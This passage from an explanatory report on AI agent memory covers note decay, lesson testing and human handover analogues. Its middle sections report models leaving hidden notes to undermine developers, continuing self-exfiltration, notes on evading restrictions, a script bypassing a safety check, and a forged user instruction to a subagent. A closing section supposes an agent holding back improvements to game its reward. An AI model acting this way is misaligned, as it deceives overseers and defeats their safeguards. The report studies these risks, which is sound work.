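and archiving it when this falls below a threshold. Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory successfully, η sets how slowly relevance fades, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note that has gone unused for 60 days has a relevance of 0.14, while one used yesterday has 0.97. An entrenched note is retrieved all the time, so its clock keeps restarting. The note about method A would never expire, though an unused note about B would.

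Deleting rarely retrieved records also fails to remove mistakes that the agent retrieves often. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, this rule shrank the hospital bank from 1,012 records to 302 with almost no change in accuracy, so it is a good way to save space. To remove those mistakes too, a note's age should be measured from the last time someone checked it, not the last time the agent used it.

Expired notes should also be removed from the prompt. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can sway an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), memories had linked "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent recognised that the correct answer to a sum was 61, but doubled it and answered 122. Warnings have a limited effect for the same reason. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references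 and decide for themselves, the coding agent's refusal rate recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate of harmful actions in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Recording where a memory came from helps when it leads to a check. Chen, Chen and colleagues labeled the records in their store by origin, but the labels made no difference unless they were related to which records were true. An agent's own answers are right about as often as what it reads, so knowing that the agent wrote a record is little help in judging whether it is true. Admitting only answers that agreed with most of the store was worse. This rule protected the majority whether it was true or false, and stores that began mostly false ended up about 99% false with every model.

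A more useful record includes what the agent observed and which notes were in its context at the time. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the developer can find the trajectories it influenced and remove or recheck them to keep the error from being reproduced. Dixit and colleagues had some success recording observations instead of diagnoses. They extracted the failed actions from the log and put them in the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that mentioned the right object rose from zero to 86%, although the agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks.

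Deliberate exploration directly addresses the habit of using method A. If the agent already has hundreds of results for A, it needs about 17 attempts with B for the expected difference of 0.20 to reach twice its standard error. An agent that tries B on 5% of its tasks would get there after about 340 tasks. If B turned out to succeed only 40% of the time, those attempts would have produced three or four fewer successes than using A.

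Wang and colleagues' system includes a rule of this kind for choosing how to use past experience, for instance by imitating successes or by analysing failures. It picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of past attempts on similar tasks, n is the number that used the option, and c sets how much the agent explores. Suppose c is 1 and the agent has ten attempts on record, nine with A, of which six succeeded, and one failure with B. Ignoring the system's other adjustments, A scores 0.67 + 0.51 = 1.18 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent gives B another chance. The full selector did better than random choice or any fixed option, but that comparison doesn't isolate the exploration bonus.

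Exploration doesn't help with refunds, because refunds really do get higher ratings. It is also a poor idea where a failed attempt does damage, such as on a company's live database.

**Re-testing** can cover both of those gaps if it uses practice tasks and a sound grader. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each new lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do and what should happen as a result. Their system applies the lesson temporarily and tests the agent on three sets of tasks: those the lesson should improve, similar-looking ones where it might mislead, and old ones the agent already does well. The system stores the lesson only if results on the first set improve enough and the other two show little harm. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the system narrows its conditions once and tests it again.

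Tang and colleagues found that only 3.6% of the lessons stored this way were harmful by their measure. The system also keeps counting each lesson's violations after storing it, and stops retrieving lessons that accumulate too many. This would catch outdated lessons, but a 60% success rate for method A doesn't count as a violation, so a person or an exploration rule still has to propose method B.

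The timing of correct answers also matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues gave their stores 15 correct answers over the 150 steps. In a first set of 15 runs per schedule, 20% of the stores ended up mostly false when the correct answers came at the beginning, 33% when they were evenly spread and 40% when they came at the end, compared with 47% with no correct answers. The exact figures are unreliable, since the figure for no correct answers rose to 79% in the larger set of runs, but the ranking of the schedules stayed the same. A developer who can make only a few checks should therefore use them on new notes, before the agent has written much that depends on those notes.

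Old notes are still worth retesting occasionally. One of the island agents had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, but it succeeded when it tried again at a greater height.

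## Can memory steer what later instances do?

The island agent's note about the rock was wrong, but it only described the island, and later sessions still had to decide what to do about it. Other notes leave the reader less room. After a day's work on the web service whose tests need Redis, an agent could write any of these:

| Note | What it does | What a careful reader would ask |
|---|---|---|
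| "The API tests require a local Redis instance." | Informs | Is it still true? |
| "Start Redis before every test run, and don't ask first." | Instructs | Who decided this, and does it apply to my task? |
| "Keep this project on Redis, whatever the team proposes." | Passes on a goal | Whose goal is it? |

An instruction in memory covers actions that the writer foresaw. A goal also affects what the reader does in situations the writer didn't foresee, because the reader has to work out what would serve it. Both can be legitimate, and an agent couldn't finish a long project without a record of what the user wants. A note is a problem when it records a goal the user never set or a permission the user never gave. A permission can also be worded as information, as in "The user has approved all deletions."

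Memory can steer later instances only if a writer leaves unauthorised instructions in its notes and a reader follows them. Suppose a writer leaves such an instruction in 2% of episodes, and a reader that sees one follows it 30% of the time. If each note reached exactly one later episode, the reader would follow an unauthorised instruction in 0.6% of episodes, and training that doubled either rate would double that figure. But notes stay in the memory bank. After 100 episodes, there is an 87% chance that the bank holds at least one such instruction, and from then on the risk depends mostly on how often readers follow the instructions they see.

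### How a reader learns to defer

Suppose a correct note saves an agent 4 steps and a wrong one adds 6. The agent can follow its notes straight away, or it can spend 1 step checking each note and ignore the wrong ones. If one note in ten is wrong, following them saves 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0 steps per note on average, while checking saves 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. Checking saves more steps only when more than one note in six is wrong, so at this error rate a trainer who rewards quick successes will teach the agent not to check. The trainer meant to reward the use of helpful notes, but if nearly all the notes in training are helpful, the agent has little reason to learn to tell them from wrong ones.

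Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, measured something close to this in coding agents. Their agents work through a chain of tasks on one code repository, and each task is an episode. At the end of each episode, the agent writes a short memory without knowing what the next task will be. The next episode starts from the edited files with that memory in the agent's context.

These memories mostly give later instances information. To decide what to keep, the researchers removed one part of the previous transcript at a time and measured how many steps the next task took. Removing the commands or the file contents added steps, but removing the agent's reasoning didn't. The memories therefore consist largely of anchors, the paper's term for places in the repository and commands that run or test the code.

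The trainer then runs eight sessions of each task. Four have no memory, three have a memory from the previous task, and one has a misplaced memory, written for a different repository. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a session that solves the task earns 250 minus the number of steps it took, and a failed session earns at most 50 for partial progress. Each step of a session with the right memory gets the credit

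(R − mean with memory) / 100 + ω · V / 100

Here R is the session's reward, and V is the mean reward with the memory minus the mean reward without it. The switch ω is 1 if the step uses an anchor that came from the memory, and 0 otherwise. An anchor doesn't count if the session had already come across it, or if the sessions without memory found it within their first eight steps.

Suppose the three sessions with memory earn 230, 220 and 0, for a mean of 150, and the four without it average 110, so V is 40. In the best session, an ordinary step gets 0.80 and a step that uses the memory gets 1.20. If the memory had lowered the average by 40 instead, the step that uses it would have got 0.40. Li and colleagues prove that adding V to every step would not change the expected gradient, just as the benefit of an inherited note does not change it under own-episode credit.

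Before training, a misplaced memory made no clear difference to the 27B model, which took 0.1 fewer steps than with no memory. After training without the extra credit for V, the model took 2.1 more steps with a misplaced memory than with none (95% interval 0.4 to 3.9). After training with that credit, it took 0.3 more (−1.2 to 2.1). The model trained with the credit still benefited from the right memory, which raised its success rate by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the other trained model.

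Ordinary reward for solving tasks quickly seems to have made the model easier to distract, even though a quarter of the memories it saw in training were misplaced. That share would have been enough to favour checking in the example above. This may be because the penalty for a bad session applies equally to all its steps, not just to the step where the model trusted the memory.

The intervals for 2.1 and 0.3 overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With the extra credit, a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model took more steps per task, averaging 72.4 compared with 63.8 without it. Both figures are well below the 91.9 steps it took before training.

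Wasting a few steps on a misplaced memory is a mild form of deference. The misplaced memories were otherwise honest notes, and none of them passed on a goal. The method would also be a poor defence against a note that raises the score illegitimately. The SKIP_SLOW tip, for example, would have a high V, so the extra credit would train the reader to follow it. The switch only recognises locations and commands, so it would not detect a reader that obeys "don't ask first".

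### How feedback becomes a standing instruction

CoReMem's memory has a fixed form. Agents with more freedom tend to write rules. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) found this in *SEABENCH* with a simulated personal assistant that manages one fictional user's affairs, including email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant's weights never change, but it can revise one of three things: its controller files (the standing rules and procedures that are always in its prompt), the way it keeps and retrieves memories, or its skills.

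Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences begins with five ordinary tasks. A language-model judge gives the agent feedback on how well it completed each task, and the agent has up to three attempts and can save what it learns. The feedback favours efficiency, completeness and consistency. It never covers safety, which the judge scores separately, and the agent doesn't see that score.

The researchers then freeze the files and give the agent five more tasks, all of which it can complete safely. A copy of the agent that never updated its files attempts the same tasks. They count a failure if the updated agent breaks a safety criterion, the copy doesn't, and a judge traces the failure to an earlier update.

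In the paper's main illustration, feedback on one task leads the agent to add a rule to its controller files. The rule helps with that task, but in a later one it leads the agent to disclose access details that the recipient doesn't need. Many of the failures from controller files came from similar rules, with words like "always" or "all future", which overrode an earlier safety instruction. In one skill, hiding sensitive details became something the agent had to request, when it should have been the default.

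All three models failed often, in somewhat different ways:

| Model | Failures after updates | Typical fault in the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 of 240 (60.8%) | Turned a local shortcut into a general assumption |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 of 240 (40.8%) | Assumed authorisation, or encouraged overconfidence |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 of 240 (30.0%) | Stressed safety in a narrow area and neglected it elsewhere |

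The updated agents failed 316 of 720 tests, while the copies without updates failed none. The gap would be much smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers' software had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the updated agent failed. A fairer comparison counts every version of a task that the software tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of those 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the copies without updates failed 833 (24.2%). Even this eight-point gap probably overstates the usual effect, since the search was still looking for failures by the updated agents. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because Kimi K2.5 did all the judging and rewriting.

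Updating skills was riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for controller files and 37.1% for memory. The failure rate for memory ranged from 18.8% for Grok 4.3 to 70.0% for Kimi K2.5.

In the selected tests, the updates also raised completion of the later tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a developer who selected memory banks by completion alone would usually have kept the files that caused the failures. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison attributes the failures to the updates as a whole, not to any one file or line.

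A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the failures that came from controller or memory files, but only 54.8% of those that came from skills. An agent's reasoning can look normal when it calls a faulty skill, because the fault is in the skill's code.

### Notes to later instances, when researchers invite them

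The agents in SEABench wrote rules to do their own work better, and apparently none of them tried to influence a successor. Evidence of a model deliberately writing notes to later instances goes back at least to May 2025, when Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version of the model. According to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Apollo found cases where the model left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. The system prompts had invited this kind of reasoning, and the attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice.

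The same card has early evidence about how a later instance responds to an earlier one's text. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that once the model believed it had begun a workable attempt to copy itself off the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic thought this was a form of excessive deference to the user, who in those tests was a past instance of the model. On that explanation, the later instance continued because the text came from someone it usually deferred to, rather than because it had a strong tendency of its own to escape.

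Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that ordinary successors sometimes acted on goals in notes left by agents that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Experiments like this show that current models can pass on goals and act on inherited ones, but they can't show how often a model would write such a note without being prompted.

### What models have done unprompted

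Most notes models write for later use are harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that in Codex, a coding product, the model can keep notes from one context window to the next so that it doesn't lose details such as why a fix failed.

In July 2026, NDTV's *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Left Notes for Its Future Self* relayed a Reuters report that an agent in OpenAI's security tests had left future versions of itself advice on getting around its restrictions. Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions in a public repository that later runs used. Nobody seems to have asked for these notes, but the agents were working on hacking tasks, so these cases are a poor guide to how agents behave in office work.

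Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case from everyday internal use. A safety check had stopped working, which held up the agent's commands. A near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages and saved the method as a new skill. The skill is an instructing note in a memory bank, and it concerns a safeguard. It could have affected a later session only if that session had loaded and followed it. Anthropic says such workarounds made up less than 0.01% of the activity it monitored and served the user's task, not an independent goal.

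Another case in the card involved a live message rather than stored memory, but it shows how a reader's caution can depend on knowing who wrote a message. Fable 5.1 had asked a subagent, a second instance under its direction, to review some code. The subagent refused to proceed without direct orders from the user, because a message from a fellow agent didn't count as consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with an instruction written as if the user had composed it, though the user had only said "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command. The first subagent could refuse because it knew the request came from another agent. A later session that finds "the user approved this" in a memory file has less evidence of who wrote it, unless the software records the author of each line.

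Current system cards report tests of parts of this problem. Anthropic's automated audit puts each model through about 4,100 simulated investigations. Its closest measure is whether the model cooperates when a prompt, supposedly from another AI instance, asks it to help undermine a safety measure or smuggle out a copy of its weights. These requests are plainly wrong, and a model could refuse all of them but still follow an inconspicuous rule in its own memory about skipping confirmations. Anthropic says the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Stored notes would matter most in those conditions.

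OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page. The model resisted them 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. This strong result may not carry over to an agent's own notes, which the agent has good reason to trust more than a stranger's web page.

### What training has been shown to reward

Two sources give direct evidence of how training affects a model's use of the memories it reads. CoReMem's comparison shows that a model became easier to distract with an irrelevant memory after training, and OpenAI found that training reinforced the use of notes left by other runs.

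There is less evidence about the writer. SEABench's agents changed their files in response to feedback, but nobody trained their weights, so a fresh copy would start without the habit. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* suggests two ways in which a model could come to write such notes. One is that agents routinely leave notes as an easy way to keep track of their work, and an agent that has strayed outside its sandbox will leave them there too. The other is that developers may train agents to cooperate by giving every agent in a shared workspace the sum of all their scores, and the habit of helping may then spread to agents on unrelated tasks.

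The second explanation is a hypothesis, but it uses the same arithmetic as cross-episode credit, except that the benefit goes to a different agent instead of a later episode. Under a shared sum, an agent would therefore earn more reward for leaving others the SKIP_SLOW tip than for leaving them an honest note.

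## What do handover notes and lessons-learned records in human organisations show?

Suppose an engineer leaving a spacecraft project could spend an afternoon writing up why a valve stuck. The note might save the next team a month, but the afternoon comes out of the engineer's own schedule. If the valve stuck because the engineer skipped a test, an honest note would also record that mistake. An agent trained with own-episode credit faces the first problem, since the time it spends on notes for later episodes comes out of its own.

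Organisations have tried paying people to write such records, ordering them to, and training them to hand over work in person.

### Infosys paid for contributions

Infosys, an Indian software company, wanted all its employees to have access to what any one of them learned on a project. It built a central website called KShop for project proposals, case studies and reusable code, but few people used it. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles in the Management of Knowledge* (Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2005) traces what happened next, using 56 interviews over three years, company documents and a researcher's 45-day stay at the company.

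In early 2001 the company began awarding points to employees who contributed to KShop or reviewed other people's contributions. Employees could exchange the points for money or prizes, and a public scoreboard showed who had the most. Within a year employees had added more than 2,400 items, and nearly a fifth of the staff had contributed at least one.

The volunteer reviewers couldn't keep up, so items of doubtful quality appeared on the site, and colleagues rated some of them highly. A manager told the researchers that some people were gaming the system. Searching also became slower. A member of the team that ran KShop described someone spending two or three days on three documents that turned out to be useless, and some employees said it was quicker to ask a colleague or start from scratch. Others, who used to share what they knew for free, began to ask why they shouldn't be paid like everyone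 else.

In April 2002 Infosys changed the scheme. The new score gave weight to users' ratings of how useful an item had been, and anyone who gave a high rating had to supply evidence for it. Reviewing earned far fewer points, and employees needed more points before they could cash them in. Over the next two quarters, the number of new items per quarter fell by about 26% and the number of new contributors by nearly 37%. Contributions later recovered at a slower pace, and users reported shorter searches and better material.

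This was a move from approval towards outcomes, although a user's rating is still an opinion. The counts are good evidence that payment raised volume. The evidence on quality is weaker because it comes from what users and managers said. It is also weaker because Infosys made several other changes at about the same time, such as giving each project team a volunteer responsible for sharing its knowledge. Payment can't have been the only motive either. According to the same manager, groups that already shared habitually and didn't care about the points contributed at least as much as the rest of the company combined.

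### Why paying for volume can lower value

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general explanation for results like this. In its model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, or several aspects of one task, and the employer can measure some better than others. Paying for one task makes the worker give more attention to it and less to the rest.

Suppose an engineer spends four hours a week on notes for successors. A note takes one hour to write and another hour to check. A checked note saves a successor three hours, while an unchecked one saves only half an hour, because the successor has to find out whether it is true. On a fixed wage, the engineer writes two checked notes, which save six hours in total. If the employer adds a bonus for each note, the engineer can double the bonus by writing four unchecked notes instead, which save two hours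 in total, a third as much.

The employer would do better with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the incentive on the measured one should be. Removing the bonus works in the example only because the engineer will spend the four hours without it.

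Their model also includes remedies other than pay. An employer can reduce the rewards for whatever competes with the neglected task, or divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his research as moving from pay for performance towards the many nonfinancial instruments that firms combine with it.

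Some agent systems already divide the work in this way. SkillOS has a separate writer, and Codex writes its memories in a background process, so writing notes doesn't take time away from the task. The writer must still trade quantity against quality, however. Growth penalties like Hy-Memory's discourage writing more, but the quality of the notes is just as hard to measure.

### NASA required lessons and got few

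NASA relied on instructions more than money to get managers to share lessons. It has had an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System, since the mid-1990s, and its rules required project managers to consult it and add to it. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, and 115 replied. *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002) reports that 43% had submitted no lesson in the previous two years, 23% had submitted one, and 27% hadn't known the system existed.

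The managers' reasons closely match the engineer's problem. They had little or no time set aside for lessons. Many were also reluctant to share negative ones in case they looked like bad managers, and one wrote that "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up".

Readers also had reasons to avoid NASA's lessons database. It held more than 900 lessons, which one official said took about two weeks to go through, and nobody reviewed a lesson for relevance after it was added. More than half of the managers found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. NASA counted how often people opened and searched the database but not how often they applied a lesson, so it couldn't tell which lessons were worth keeping.

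Organisations can also draw a lesson and then not apply it. After NASA lost its Mars Observer spacecraft in the early 1990s, one conclusion was that a spacecraft should transmit data on its condition during critical moments. Engineers later designed the Mars Polar Lander without any means of doing so during its descent. The lander was lost in December 1999, and investigators had to work out the probable cause without those data.

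Ten years after the first audit, little had improved. For the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), auditors questioned the managers of 28 missions launched between 2005 and 2011:

| Project managers who | Number out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Used the database | 16 |
| Contributed to it | 12 |
| Knew of the rule requiring contributions | 10 |
| Described the database as useful | 6 |

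One manager said that documenting lessons is "essentially unfunded scope" for a flight project, because money and time are nearly always short and the team breaks up soon after launch. A policy change in 2007 had made the problem worse. Managers had been supposed to record lessons throughout a project, but after the change they only had to do so at the end, when the people who made the early decisions might have left.

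Funding and compliance with procedure do not explain how many lessons each centre contributed. Between 2008 and 2010 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for lessons-learned work and supplied 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide activities, and supplied five. They were the only two of the ten centres that fully followed NASA's procedure for collecting lessons, so following it did not ensure that a centre contributed many. People can also meet a requirement to read lessons without learning anything from them. One manager had searched the database and found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box."

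These figures cover only one database, so they understate how much NASA's staff learned from each other. Managers also shared experience in reviews, talks and informal conversations. One manager had entered nothing in the database because the team applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the same series, and so benefited from them itself.

The first audit did find schemes that tied payment to later use. NASA's Langley Research Center paid scientists for shared knowledge only after someone had documented its reuse, and Ford rewarded employees whose lessons the company adopted. Both resemble cross-episode credit. The auditors didn't measure how either scheme affected the number or quality of lessons, so the Infosys change is better evidence on that point.

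### Hospitals trained the writer and the reader

Handovers between hospital doctors have a much shorter delay. A doctor going off shift briefs the one coming on, who may need the information within the hour. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a way of improving these handovers in nine children's residency programmes in the United States and Canada. It is called I-PASS, after the five things each handover should contain:

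- how ill the patient is
- a summary of the case
- a list of things to do
- what might go wrong and what to do about it
- a summary by the receiving doctor of what he or she has just heard

The doctors, all still in training, attended a two-hour workshop and practised in an hour of role-play. Senior doctors then watched real handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals built the format into their written handover documents.

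At each hospital the researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses looked for possible errors in records, orders and staff reports. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken part of the handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, almost the same as before.

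The study had no control group of hospitals over the same period, so something else may have contributed to the fall in errors. That is less likely because harm that better care could not have prevented hardly changed, and handovers became more complete, with large increases in every element the researchers checked. But although handovers improved at all nine hospitals, errors fell significantly at only six. The nurses who collected the data also knew which period they were in, and the two physicians initially agreed on only about 70% of classifications. Because the hospitals introduced everything at once, the study can't show whether the format, the practice or the feedback mattered most.

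A larger follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the programme would work outside children's wards and without the close supervision of a trial. Experienced mentors coached local teams at 32 hospitals. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. Harm that doctors attributed to bad handovers fell by 47%.

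The 47% reduction is weaker evidence than the smaller reduction in the first study. It is based on harm reported in surveys by doctors who had taken the training, and nobody searched the patients' records. The 32 hospitals had all applied to take part. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company did the analysis.

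The habit of following a handover format can fade once attention moves elsewhere. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's department where use of the I-PASS elements had slipped after a strong start. With a new handover tool, doctors included 47% of the elements. After retraining they included 67%, still below the earlier level and the target of 90%. Yet all the doctors who answered a survey said the tool had improved handovers. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff were highly satisfied with a similar tool but rarely used it, and stopped when the pilot ended. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a memory system works.

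In these handovers, unlike in NASA's database, the writer knows who the reader is and roughly what that person will need. The reader is also present, can ask questions, and has to repeat the main points, which exposes gaps while the writer can still fill them. Any of these differences might explain why hospitals succeeded where NASA didn't, but no study has varied them one at a time.

### Records that make the next result look better

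People who write records can also gain from making them misleading. A new chief executive, for example, can reduce the recorded value of what the company owns. Suppose a company earns 100 a year before allowing for wear on a machine. The accounts value the machine at 100 and spread that cost over its remaining five years, at 20 a year. The new chief executive declares that the machine is worth only 50:

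| Reported profit | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write-off | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Half written off at once | 40 | 90 | 400 |

The company has earned the same amount either way, but the new chief executive can blame the first year on their predecessor, and then profit more than doubles. The entry lowers the baseline for later results, just as recording a 25-minute build as taking 40 minutes does.

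Pourciau (1993), in *Earnings Management and Nonroutine Executive Changes*, found that when a company's top executive had left unexpectedly, the incoming executive made accounting choices that lowered profit in the year of the change and raised it in the next. Incoming executives also recorded large write-offs in the first year. This doesn't prove manipulation, because companies often replace an executive when they are doing badly, and some of their assets really have lost value. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, attribute most of the financial changes they studied around such departures to poor performance.

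Workers can also protect an easy baseline by keeping an improvement off the record. Roy (1952), in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*, describes working as a drill operator in a factory that paid by the piece. On well-paid jobs, the operators limited their output to about $1.25 an hour in earnings because they expected management to retime the job and cut the piece rate if they earned more. Anyone who found a faster method had good reason not to tell the people who set the rates.

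The same incentive could arise for an agent under cross-episode credit. Suppose an agent has found a way to cut ten minutes from a build, and each episode scores 1 if it beats the recorded time by at least two minutes. Using the whole improvement at once would score 1 and leave a record that is hard to beat, while revealing two minutes at a time would score 1 in each of five episodes. Under own-episode credit, the agent gains nothing by holding back. A reward proportional to the minutes saved would also remove the incentive, because the total would be the same either way.

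Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a human version of the stored answer. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Whether people or agents write them, notes take effort now and help only later, and it is tempting to measure how many are written. A developer who rewards the number of saved skills should expect something like the first year of KShop at Infosys. But developers can measure a note's value by running the same task with and without it. Infosys and NASA had no such test. NASA, for example, could not repeat the Mars Polar Lander mission to measure the value of a lesson.

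The fixed wage is harder to transfer to agent training. Some Infosys employees shared knowledge without payment, and leaving their pay unchanged would not have stopped them. But an agent credited only for its own episode is discouraged from writing any note that lowers its current score, even when no bonus is offered. To imitate a fixed wage, a trainer would have to keep the effort spent on notes from lowering the score, for instance by not counting those steps.

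A model that records its own mistake has no career to protect, and there is no reason to assume that it fears blame. But a trainer can accidentally create the same pressure to hide mistakes if the grader reads the notes along with the work. An agent that writes "I skipped the slow tests" then scores lower than one that leaves it out, much as admitting a flaw could lower the score in Biddulph and Carroll's word-chain task. Withholding the notes from that episode's grader would remove this penalty.

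The largest difference is that the writer and the reader are often copies of one model. This should make notes easier to understand, since both copies share background knowledge and read abbreviations the same way. Unlike the satellite team, though, the writer doesn't benefit from writing the notes unless the trainer uses cross-episode credit.

Copies also tend to have the same blind spots. A doctor coming on shift may notice that a colleague has forgotten to mention an allergy, but a second copy of a model may take for granted whatever the first one did. The first copy's context window has usually gone by the time the second reads the note, so the second can't ask it questions. The nearest equivalent to the receiving doctor's summary is ASPIRE's verifier, the fresh agent that must reproduce a repair from the written proposal alone. A developer could also start the reader while the writer's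 context still exists, so that the reader can ask about whatever the note leaves out.
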